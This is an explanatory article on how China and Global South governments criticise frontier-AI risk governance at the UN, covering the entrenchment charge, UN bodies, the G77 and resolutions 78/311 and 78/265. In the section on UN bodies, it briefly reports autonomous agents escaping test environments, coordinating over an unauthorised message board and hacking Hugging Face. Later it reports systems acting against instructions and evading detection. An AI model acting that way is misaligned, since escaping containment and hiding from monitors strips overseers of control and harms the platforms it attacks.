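# Chinese and Global South criticism of AI risk governance at the United Nations

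## The forums, the groups of states and the dispute

Since 2023, the member states of the United Nations have argued about how to govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some governments, many researchers and several companies that build these systems want international rules against catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a vast scale, such as an AI-aided biological attack or the loss of human control over AI systems. China and many governments of the Global South (a loose political term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) reply that such rules can also protect the countries and companies that already lead in AI.

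Speakers put both positions to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, said badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "We could lose control of the future to AI", as Borenstein and Peltz reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). Both men had already called for slower AI development, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said his government took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but added that "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026). According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he argued that if a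 few set the pace while restrictions hold everyone else back, existing gaps will widen and a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion.

### The entrenchment charge and its three versions

Dar was making a mild form of the entrenchment charge, also called ladder-kicking, which holds that limits on advanced AI would lock in the lead of the states and companies now in front. If every developer of a frontier model had to pass a costly safety test or hold a licence, the leading firms could comply with the money, chips and staff they already have. Some of them also helped to devise the tests. A newcomer would have to build a compliance department at the same time as its model, so the requirement could protect the leaders even if nobody intended it to.

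Some people suspect intent, and not only in developing countries. Analysts and former government evaluators said that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The American lead is large. In August 2025, American models received about 93% of website traffic to the main language-model services and Chinese models about 6%, according to RAND figures cited in Lean's *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (2026).

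Three different claims go under the heading of the entrenchment charge, and speakers often run them together.

One argument is that catastrophic risk is unreal, so rules would hold back useful technology to prevent an imaginary harm. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, came close to this in the General Assembly when he said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." But he also said that AI could be used "to wage war", so he wasn't denying danger in general. The bluntest denial that month came from the United States, the leading AI power, whose president, Donald Trump, dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). China's government, by contrast, publicly acknowledges AI risks. Its delegate told the Security Council in 2023 that AI should not become a "runaway horse", as Reuters'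 *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) reported. On 14 September 2026, Chinese authorities published version 3.0 of a framework that classifies AI safety risks, as Zhang noted in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (2026).

A government can instead accept that the risk is real but think diplomats give it too much priority. On this view, the more pressing problem is the AI divide, the gap between countries in access to AI and in the ability to develop and govern it. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, warned the Assembly about that divide and asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. His emphasis is consistent with this view but doesn't prove he holds it, since a leader can ask for this help and also fear the risk.

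The remaining version of the criticism accepts that the risk is real and may even be urgent, but objects that the wrong countries are writing the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in making, Dunya News reported. India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to Jiemian News' *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026).

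Each claim needs a different answer. Technical evidence about what AI systems can do is relevant to whether the risk is real, but has almost no bearing on who should write the rules. Giving developing states a seat in the negotiations would address the complaint about who writes the rules, but would not satisfy a government that thinks the whole exercise is paranoid. The claims also differ in the policies they allow, since someone who objects only to who writes the rules could support strict limits if all states negotiated them. Some Southern critics want more regulation than the incumbents do. Lean reported that two networks of civil society groups from developing countries asked in July 2026 for a worldwide halt to selling or using AI that seriously endangers human rights, such as spyware and social scoring.

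### What each UN body can do

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations and do not legally bind even the governments that vote for them. It does have the final word on some internal matters. It sets the UN's budget, creates new UN bodies, and appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation. Heads of state and ministers give speeches in the General Debate each September. Most of the drafting then moves to six committees, on which every member state sits.

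In 2026, 128 of 194 delegations mentioned AI in the General Debate, up from 5 four years earlier and more than spoke about climate change or human rights, according to figures from the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, in Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). The count includes any mention of AI, whatever the speaker's position, so it covers both President Javier Milei of Argentina, who promised not to regulate AI preemptively, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye, who asked for a UN convention.

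Five of the Security Council's fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can veto a resolution. The Council can bind every UN member, but its remit is peace and security, so a government that wants to raise AI there has to present it as a security matter. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems in September 2026, and France, which chaired it, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said that any technology with an impact on war-fighting and sovereignty was "squarely within the purview of the Council", as quoted in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning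 from tech leaders* (2026). It would be much harder to present the price of computing power in Kinshasa as a security matter.

The Security Council has mostly held briefings and debates on AI. A binding rule would need the consent of the United States, whose science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told members that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He took the same position a year earlier (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). It would also need the consent of Russia, whose deputy ambassador said that states should decide on controls at the national level (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). Slovenia wanted a text on AI and security at the end of 2025, and the result was a joint statement by four of the fifteen members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece (Stimson Center, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*). Military uses of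 AI are easier to place on the agenda, and the Council met on them again on 24 November 2026 (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

The Assembly has also set up two bodies for AI. One is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where all member states, companies, academics and civil society groups discuss international cooperation. It cannot make rules. The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

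The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess evidence. According to the Center on International Cooperation, in September 2026 the panel published an account of how autonomous agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel can establish that such an incident occurred and explain why it matters, but it cannot order a company or government to act.

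Developing countries have a majority in the UN forums that cannot make binding decisions. Only the Security Council can bind member states, and the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each have a veto there.

### The Group of 77 and its relation to China

Developing countries usually negotiate at the UN through the Group of 77. Seventy-seven of them formed it in 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development, to bargain together over trade and aid. The group has kept its name but now lists 134 members, about two thirds of the General Assembly. The chair rotates among Africa, the Asia-Pacific region, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Members agree on a common position, which the chair reads out, and each government can also speak for itself.

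The Group of 77 lists China as a member. The Chinese government gives the group money and political support but does not consider China a member, so the two issue joint statements as the "Group of 77 and China". This lets China speak with the developing countries while pursuing its own initiatives, such as the Global AI Governance Initiative that President Xi Jinping announced in 2023.

A joint statement shows what all the members could accept, which may be less than any one of them wants. The group includes rich states such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, some of the world's poorest countries, and rivals such as India and Pakistan. On AI, they all support capacity building, meaning help with the skills, computing power, data, institutions and money a country needs to use, build and govern the technology. China drafted Assembly resolution 78/311 on capacity building, which the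 Assembly adopted in July 2024.

### The frontier-risk agenda and the summits

The other side of the dispute supports the frontier-risk agenda, a group of proposals to test, limit, license or slow frontier AI because it could cause very large harm. The agenda belongs to no single bloc. A typical recent version is the appeal that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026, which calls for tests before a model's release, independent evaluation, common standards and work towards an international institution. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, 22 leaders supported it at launch.

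The briefers at the Council two days later made narrower requests, which Xinhua reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei proposed agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments and shared tests for misuse and loss of control. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power as three threats. Dar had also complained about concentration of power, so the two camps' concerns partly overlap.

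This agenda developed mainly outside the UN, in a series of summits whose hosts choose the guests and the theme. The series has no charter, voting rules or permanent secretariat, and its declarations are voluntary. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration there that referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria were among the signatories, so the claim that the summits left out developing countries altogether is too strong, although most of them were not invited.

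At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models. The emphasis shifted in February 2025, when France called its Paris meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more room to investment and public-interest uses. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. India, the first developing country to host one of these summits, held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and made development its main theme. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027.

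Governments also talk in smaller settings. In September 2026, the United States and China held their first AI dialogue under the current US administration, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

### US controls on chip exports

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China, saying China could use them to modernise its military. It tightened the rules a year later, partly to stop shipments to China through other countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much wider rule, which let 18 close partners buy freely, set quotas for most other countries, including India, and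 excluded China. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025 and in December announced it would allow some sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to approved Chinese customers.

Officially, an export licence governs who may buy a chip, while a safety test governs whether a developer may release a model. Critics treat them as one policy partly because the Biden administration promoted both and measured both in computing power. Its 2023 order on AI safety made companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the 2025 export rule used the same figure to restrict the transfer of closed models' parameters abroad. The practical effect can also look the same from outside, since a country that cannot buy enough chips to train a frontier model will be affected by frontier rules only as a customer. However, the Trump administration has kept chip licensing in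 some form while opposing international safety rules, which is hard to explain if they are a single policy.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **18 July 2023:** The Security Council holds its first meeting on AI.
- **17 October 2023:** The United States tightens its chip export controls.
- **18 October 2023:** Xi Jinping announces the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
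- **21 March 2024:** The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI, from a US draft.
- **21–22 May 2024:** South Korea and Britain co-host the Seoul summit.
- **1 July 2024:** The General Assembly adopts resolution 78/311 on capacity building.
- **22 September 2024:** The General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, which calls for a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI.
- **10–11 February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
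- **26 August 2025:** The General Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- **24 September 2025:** The Security Council debates AI under South Korea's presidency.
- **25 September 2025:** The General Assembly launches the Global Dialogue in New York.
- **31 December 2025:** Four Security Council members issue a joint statement on AI.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
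- **6–7 July 2026:** The Global Dialogue holds its first full session in Geneva.
- **14 September 2026:** China publishes its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0.
- **21 September 2026:** Finland and Norway launch their appeal for control of frontier models.
- **23 September 2026:** The Security Council meets on the risks of frontier AI.
- **28 September 2026:** The General Debate closes, with AI in 128 of 194 speeches.
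- **24 November 2026:** The Security Council discusses AI and drones in war.

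## China's case against exclusive AI governance

The Global AI Governance Initiative contains both China's version of the entrenchment charge and a safety programme. Xi Jinping announced the text, which is about two pages long, in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing meeting for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure scheme. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023), then China's ambassador to the UN, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the initiative as a General Assembly document. He filed it under five agenda items, which ranged from technology for sustainable development to the treaty that bans biological weapons.

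Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls. It was probably a response to the whole policy of chip controls rather than to that week's change, since governments rarely draft such texts overnight and its main complaint was older. As the Oxford doctoral student Huang pointed out in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, China had already denounced "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development in a position paper on AI ethics in November 2022, a month after the first chip controls. Huang also noted that the Bletchley summit was two weeks after Xi's announcement, and thought the announcement helped China set the tone beforehand.

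### The clauses of the Initiative

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs puts most of its case against exclusion in one paragraph of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China says all states have the same right to build and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The mention of social systems protects China in particular, since it would rule out a group that admits only democracies. China also opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". At the UN, "unilateral coercive measures" usually means economic sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised. China names no country, but because the phrase appears alongside "supply chain", the obvious target is the American chip controls.

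In the same paragraph, China calls for sharing AI knowledge and making the technology available to the public under open-source terms. This may be the most useful clause in the document for a country that can't afford to train its own model, because anyone can run and adapt a freely published model without its maker's permission. But the clause doesn't require anyone to publish anything, and China doesn't say whether it should cover the most capable models.

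China proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with stricter management for more dangerous categories of system. It says developers should make AI more explainable and predictable, ensure that it "always remains under human control", and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. China also asks countries to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. A supporter of frontier-risk rules could accept nearly all of this, but China does not specify who runs the tests, what counts as failing one, or what happens to a model that fails, and such rules depend on those details.

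The call for openness is also hard to reconcile with the call for AI that someone can always monitor and trace. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), the developer can't recall it or see who is using it, and a user with some skill can remove its safeguards. China could resolve this by exempting the most dangerous models from the call for openness, but the Initiative contains no such exemption.

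China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about establishing an international body to govern AI, which is a weaker commitment than agreeing to create one. It also wants a gradual approach, respect for differences between countries' policies, and decisions by consensus, which would let any government, including China's, hold up a rule it disliked.

### From closed clubs to a right to choose

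China had made the complaint about exclusion in the Security Council three months before the Initiative. At the Council's first AI meeting, in July 2023, Zhang Jun accused "certain developed countries" of seeking technological hegemony, building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing other countries' technological development, according to the verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2023). Huang quoted the same line in the singular, as "a certain developed country", and read it as referring to American chip controls. Either way, China's complaint in 2023 was that others were obstructing its access to things it needed to build AI.

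By December 2024, China's criticism also covered rule-making. Zhang (2024), in *AI is not a cake for a small group of people*, reported that China's new ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI was not a cake for a small group to divide, at a meeting chaired by US Secretary of State Antony Blinken. Fu said a handful of countries should not determine AI's global governance. According to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting, he also said China opposed "imposing on others rules formulated by a small number of countries", a phrase with no close equivalent in Zhang Jun's speech. Fu recalled that Xi had told the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro that AI must not become a game for the rich and the powerful. Fu used a similar line about rich countries and rich people in September 2026.

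Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu returned to the chip controls in September 2025. In the United Nations' transcript of his speech, he rejected severing supply chains and erecting "high fences around a small yard", a reference to the Biden administration's own description of its technology controls. He also warned against "overstretching the concept of national security". The official English summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), omits both phrases and mentions only opposition to unilateralism and protectionism. The next day, at the launch of the Global Dialogue, Ma asked for equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits for all countries, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025).

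China added to its case in July 2026, when its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, told the Global Dialogue that digital sovereignty means a country's right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides*, 2026). Two weeks later China submitted a position paper to a new UN forum on cybersecurity. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), a report in the state-owned Global Times, presented it as a paper on AI sovereignty. The paper itself, *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), is about cyber governance and uses the term "digital sovereignty" instead. Under that heading, China says every country has the right to choose its own path of AI development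 and its own AI technologies, products and services.

This change suits China's new position in the market. In 2023, as Huang wrote, China was falling behind on the most advanced systems, and it needed access to inputs. By 2026 Chinese companies were giving away capable open-weight models and undercutting American ones on price. A right to choose AI products protects the Kenyan or Indonesian government from American pressure to avoid Chinese models. It also protects Chinese suppliers, so China now has an exporter's interest in the principle, though that doesn't make the principle bad for buyers.

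The position paper also extends China's criticism from governments to companies. China wrote that private-sector governance should not replace governance by states, and that "small-circle governance" should not replace international governance. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council on what the rules should be.

At that meeting, on 23 September 2026, Fu argued that exclusion is itself a danger. Shang and Tan reported him as saying that forcing countries to choose sides would split technical standards, make systems incompatible and create serious hidden dangers for global security. In a harsher passage carried by Jiemian News, he said such practices politicised technology and served attempts by certain major powers to monopolise technological advantage and seek "digital hegemony". Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible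 manner* (2026) reports that on 24 November, in a debate on technology and conflict, he told the Council that countries should avoid overstretching national security, erecting technological barriers and "inciting bloc confrontation". Ma had already used the phrase about national security fourteen months earlier.

Throughout, China repeated some demands almost word for word: a central role for the UN, a greater voice for developing countries, help for those countries to build AI capacity (the subject of resolution 78/311), and restraint in military uses of AI.

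### What China has said about losing control of AI

China's strongest language about loss of control is also its earliest, from a July 2023 speech in which Zhang Jun said AI's effects "may exceed human cognitive boundaries". He asked countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people could "press the pause button at critical moments". He also wanted leading companies to avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences. The well-known phrase "runaway horse" comes from Reuters' report of this speech, while the official UN translation has "wild horse".

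Later speeches are milder. In December 2024, Fu still wanted AI to be "genuinely safe, reliable, fair and under control", but his examples of systemic threats were hacker attacks and data fraud, and he warned against letting fear "paralyse our progress". His most specific point about human control concerned nuclear weapons. Xi and President Biden had just agreed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use them. In 2025, Ma called in a single sentence for AI to remain under human control and for countries to prevent weapons that operate without human intervention.

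In September 2026, three briefers raised loss of control at a meeting where Fu also spoke. Bengio told members that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, Xinhua reported. Fu replied, in Shang and Tan's summary, that countries should improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against AI's "endogenous and derivative" risks, roughly those that arise inside the technology and those that follow from its use. That description could cover an AI system that escapes its operators, but the reported speech proposes nothing like the pause button. Fu did insist that humans keep the final decision, but he was talking about military AI. In November, his example of danger was that AI and unmanned systems could escalate conflicts.

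In the Security Council, at least, China has narrowed its general warning of 2023 to one about weapons. This is partly because the Council deals with war, but Zhang Jun gave his broader warning there too. Chinese officials may also have become less keen on a pause as Chinese companies caught up, though the speeches don't confirm this.

China has not begun to deny the risk. In its July 2026 position paper, it asked countries to promote global standards for "testing and assessing the risk levels of AI large models", which is more specific about what to test than anything in the Initiative. The scope of the tests is unclear. Tao and Sun described them as tests of cybersecurity risk. If so, they might not cover a model's tendency to deceive its operators.

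### The argument as premises

China's diplomats have not set out their argument step by step. Assembled from the Initiative, the speeches and the position paper, and mostly in their vocabulary, it runs like this:

1. AI bears on the future of humanity, and governing it is a common task for all countries.
2. All countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI and to choose whose AI they use.
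3. Certain developed countries, seeking technological hegemony, form exclusive groups and erect barriers that obstruct other countries' AI development, and they overstretch the concept of national security to justify it.
4. These practices slow progress, widen the gap between North and South and split technical standards, so they endanger global security.
5. A small number of countries should not impose on others the rules that they have written.
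6. The UN is the most universal and representative organisation of governments.

China argues that countries should manage AI risks through rules broadly agreed at the UN, including by testing systems and keeping them under human control, and should reject exclusive groups and technological barriers.

China's argument belongs with the claim that the wrong countries are writing the rules. It doesn't depend on catastrophic risk being unreal or exaggerated. If anything, its first premise is stronger if the risk is large.

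### From export controls to safety rules

The complaint about obstruction (premise 3) and the account of the damage it does (premise 4) are mainly about export controls. The objection to rules written by a few (premise 5) and the case for the UN (premise 6) are about governance, which includes safety rules. The equal right to develop AI (premise 2) applies to both.

Much of China's case against export controls holds up. The United States does restrict which countries can buy advanced chips, and it designed the restrictions to hold China back. Washington's stated reason is Chinese military modernisation, and China calls this sort of reason a pretext. But Zhang Jun told the Council in 2023 that military AI "may lead to major changes in the way of warfare", so it is hard to argue that the American worry is invented. China also restricts some of its own technology exports. The stronger complaint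 is that a government can stretch the idea of national security to cover commercial advantage.

The chip controls don't show that safety rules would also exclude China. Export licences depend on the destination, so a French laboratory can buy a chip that a Chinese one can't. A pre-release test, if the testers are honest, depends on what the model does, and a Chinese model can pass it. China can use the chip controls as an argument against safety rules only if it also assumes, roughly, that governments that have used national security to exclude rivals will use AI safety in the same way.

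Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, offered a version of that premise in December 2024. He told the Council that the United States had helped to write the rules of world trade, then blocked the World Trade Organization when American dominance waned. He expected it to impose AI rules on others while exempting itself. He cited four Russian technology companies that Washington had blacklisted eight days earlier as evidence that the exclusion had begun. The record he described is some reason to distrust the United States, but it has little bearing on rules that other countries propose.

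Better evidence came in June 2026. According to a Reuters report that Tao and Sun cited, the US administration moved to block people outside the United States from Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, and the company abruptly suspended access worldwide. The administration was applying the reasoning behind the chip controls to finished models. This is the closest case so far to what China says it fears, because "national security" can refer both to the harm a model might do and to the advantage it gives its owner. Still, this was one government's decision about its own company, and no international safety standard required it.

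Other evidence also counts against the missing premise. The United States runs the chip controls but opposes international safety rules. Speaking directly after Ma in September 2025, Michael Kratsios listed "so-called existential risk" among what he called ideological fixations. A year later, Shang and Tan reported, he said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. But at the same 2026 meeting, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN framework. China has asked for roughly this procedure since 2023, and its premises give it no grounds to object to Barrot's proposal.

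Bengio's proposal is a harder case because he called for the licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*), and an authority can refuse a licence. China's objection would not apply if each country licensed its own developers under a standard agreed at the UN. It would apply in full if a group of allied countries wrote the standard among themselves and shut unlicensed models out of their markets, even if the tests were technically excellent. The objection to export controls therefore extends to some safety rules but not others, depending on who writes the standard and who can withhold the licence.

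China's argument also doesn't address a kind of entrenchment that worries smaller countries, because China is defending the equal standing of states and not the ability of newcomers to compete. An expensive test could satisfy all six premises if all states had agreed to it and it applied equally to everyone. Large Chinese companies could pay for it as easily as American ones, but a start-up in Kinshasa probably couldn't.

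China's choice of forum is awkward too. Fu objected to a handful of countries deciding how the world governs AI, yet Ma told the Security Council, where China has a veto, that the Council's role in AI governance was "indispensable". Russia, which also has a veto, has at least argued consistently that the Council is the wrong place for the subject. China would answer that the Council is part of the UN and acts for all UN members, but a small state without a seat may not see much difference between the Council and a handful of countries.

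### Borrowed language and protected access

Huang argued that China framed the Initiative in terms of AI security, mirroring British and American proposals for model evaluations, risk management and trustworthiness, while using it to protect China's access to AI and its national sovereignty. In his view, calling for a UN institution both won favour among developing countries and pushed back against American chip controls. His evidence included a 2021 UNESCO declaration against mass surveillance, which China signed even though it would have banned some of China's own practices. His editor at the newsletter ChinaTalk added that the call for open-source AI was awkward because China's internet regulator had recently banned the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

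It seems clear that China is protecting its access, and its diplomats hardly hide this. It is less clear that China borrowed its proposals for tests and tiers of risk. Huang himself credited China with arguably the most ambitious AI regulation of the time, including an auditing system and an incident database, so its officials had their own experience to draw on.

He also noticed that the official English text of the Initiative uses "security" where earlier statements had "safety", and suggested that this, along with a move away from the language of ethics, could indicate more pragmatic concerns. The word choice is weak evidence because Chinese has a single term, *anquan*, for both, and translators choose which English word to use. For example, the UN transcript of Ma's September 2025 speech has "safety and controllability" where the foreign ministry's summary has "security and controllability".

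Huang thought the safety clauses were relatively concrete and could help democracies work with China on shared dangers such as those from frontier models, much as they had on climate and nuclear issues. He also thought Western governments should offer developing countries safe and fair access to AI, because otherwise those countries might find a voice only in forums where China has undue leverage. Negotiating the details that the Initiative leaves blank would test whether China is serious about the clauses, starting with whether outside evaluators could examine a Chinese model before its release.

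## The Group of 77's case that AI is first a development question

China's argument is mostly about the equal standing of states. The Group of 77 accepts that principle but has a more practical complaint. Most of its members lack the computing power, data and trained people to build or regulate AI, and the Group thinks international talks on AI should start from that shortage. The Group takes some of its language from resolution 78/311, China's General Assembly text on capacity building.

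### How the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311

China's diplomats held four rounds of consultations with member states on their draft, along with bilateral talks, according to *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), a report from the state news agency Xinhua carried by China Daily. More than 140 countries had co-sponsored the text by 1 July 2024, when the Assembly adopted it without a vote because no government objected strongly enough to ask for one. The report described this as "over 140 countries saying yes", though the figure refers to co-sponsors, not votes.

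Accounts differ on the number of sponsors. Correa (2024), in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*, counted "over 27 developing countries including China". He was probably using the draft as first circulated, since governments can add their names until the Assembly acts on it.

The United States supported the resolution, as Lederer (2024) reported in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*. Lederer also reported that Fu Cong thanked the Americans for their "positive role", but neither the support nor the thanks shows that the United States co-sponsored the resolution. There is better evidence of that in the White House's summary of the Biden–Xi meeting in Lima that November, which mentioned that the two countries had co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions. China had been one of 123 co-sponsors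 of the American resolution in March.

### What the governments agreed to

A UN resolution opens with a preamble, in which governments record what they believe or worry about, followed by numbered operative paragraphs, which contain their requests. The General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) has fifteen operative paragraphs.

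The governments resolve to bridge divides in AI between and within countries, while "minimizing its risks" and speeding up progress on the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030 (paragraph 1). They encourage each state to include AI capacity in its national plans and ask for more finance and technical help for developing countries (paragraph 2). They also insist on respect for international law and human rights (paragraph 3) and call for wider access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills (paragraph 4).

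In paragraph 5, the most concrete, the Assembly encourages developed countries, and "those developing countries in a position to do so", to train people, share knowledge, set up joint research laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". That last phrase means the owner of a technology can refuse to transfer it. The phrase about developing countries allows for China, which offers this kind of help and considers itself a developing country.

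Most of the other paragraphs are about who should give help and who should receive it. In paragraph 8, the Assembly asks governments and companies to remove barriers facing women, disabled people, Indigenous Peoples and poor communities. In paragraphs 9 and 10, it asks UN agencies and development banks to contribute. In paragraph 15, it asks the Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources" (without new money), on the particular difficulties of developing countries.

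China got less than it wanted on the UN's role. Fu told reporters that China hoped to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, but in paragraph 12 governments support a central role for the UN in "international development cooperation", a role it has had for decades.

Governments say in the preamble that the resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. This exclusion does not cover the frontier models that companies sell to the public, so the drafters could have addressed misuse of these models or loss of control over them, but they mentioned risks only in general terms. Fu told reporters on the day of the adoption that countries needed to reduce "the dangers and the risks" of AI development, and that China would support a separate resolution on military uses.

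### The clause on business

The Assembly calls in paragraph 6 for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, from design to use. Chinese state media usually shorten this to "open, fair and non-discriminatory". Fu made clear that China wanted this wording to oppose US investment restrictions. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and Fu told reporters that such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment.

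The wording came from the United States, or the United States had at least accepted it first. Governments had already recognised a need for more collaboration to promote a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" in paragraph 9 of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the US-led resolution 78/265. China took the phrase from a long paragraph about the private sector and made it a separate demand on the whole international community.

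The United States could accept this because nobody defined "non-discriminatory". The paragraph also applies only to "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, so an American official could argue that it doesn't cover a risky one. In a similar compromise in the preamble, governments note with concern that actions "inconsistent with international law and the Charter" could hinder AI development. China puts American technology controls in that category. The United States thinks its controls are lawful, so it could agree to the sentence without conceding anything.

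### The Chinese and American resolutions compared

| Subject | Resolution 78/265 (US-led, March 2024) | Resolution 78/311 (China-led, July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Paragraph 6: test systems and reduce risks before deployment; let users and outsiders report flaws, misuse and incidents; secure systems physically; promote human oversight | Preamble: systems "should be safe, secure and trustworthy". Paragraph 1: minimise risks. Paragraph 7: weigh benefits and risks when scaling up digital tools such as open-source AI |
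| Human rights | Paragraph 5: respect human rights, and stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to those rights | Paragraphs 2 and 3: respect human rights. Paragraph 8: remove barriers facing disadvantaged groups |
| Access | Paragraphs 1 and 4: bridge AI divides; help developing countries with infrastructure, data, computing power and finance; transfer technology on mutually agreed terms | Paragraphs 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 to 13: the same aims in more detail, with joint laboratories, training centres and support for national strategies |
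| Trade | Paragraph 9: recognises the need for collaboration on a non-discriminatory business environment; encourages competition policy | Paragraph 6: calls for that environment. Paragraph 7: fair competition. Preamble: concern about unlawful actions that hinder AI |

The two resolutions differ most on safety. The American resolution has a paragraph with seventeen sub-paragraphs, many of them about testing, monitoring and safeguards, while China's includes no requests for testing before deployment or for human oversight. On human rights, the American resolution includes a request to "refrain from or cease the use of" certain systems, the closest either resolution comes to a ban. China co-sponsored the American resolution but included no such request in its own.

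The two texts are much closer on access than their reputations suggest. Both contain the same commitment to bridge "the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". The American text even calls for governments to mobilise technology transfer and finance "urgently".

Resolution 78/311 reaffirms the American resolution by name, and Fu called the two texts complementary. It doesn't criticise frontier-risk rules or suggest that safety tests could hold anyone back, and it doesn't mention frontier models, licences or limits on computing power. China shifted the Assembly's emphasis from how to make AI safe to who can build and use it.

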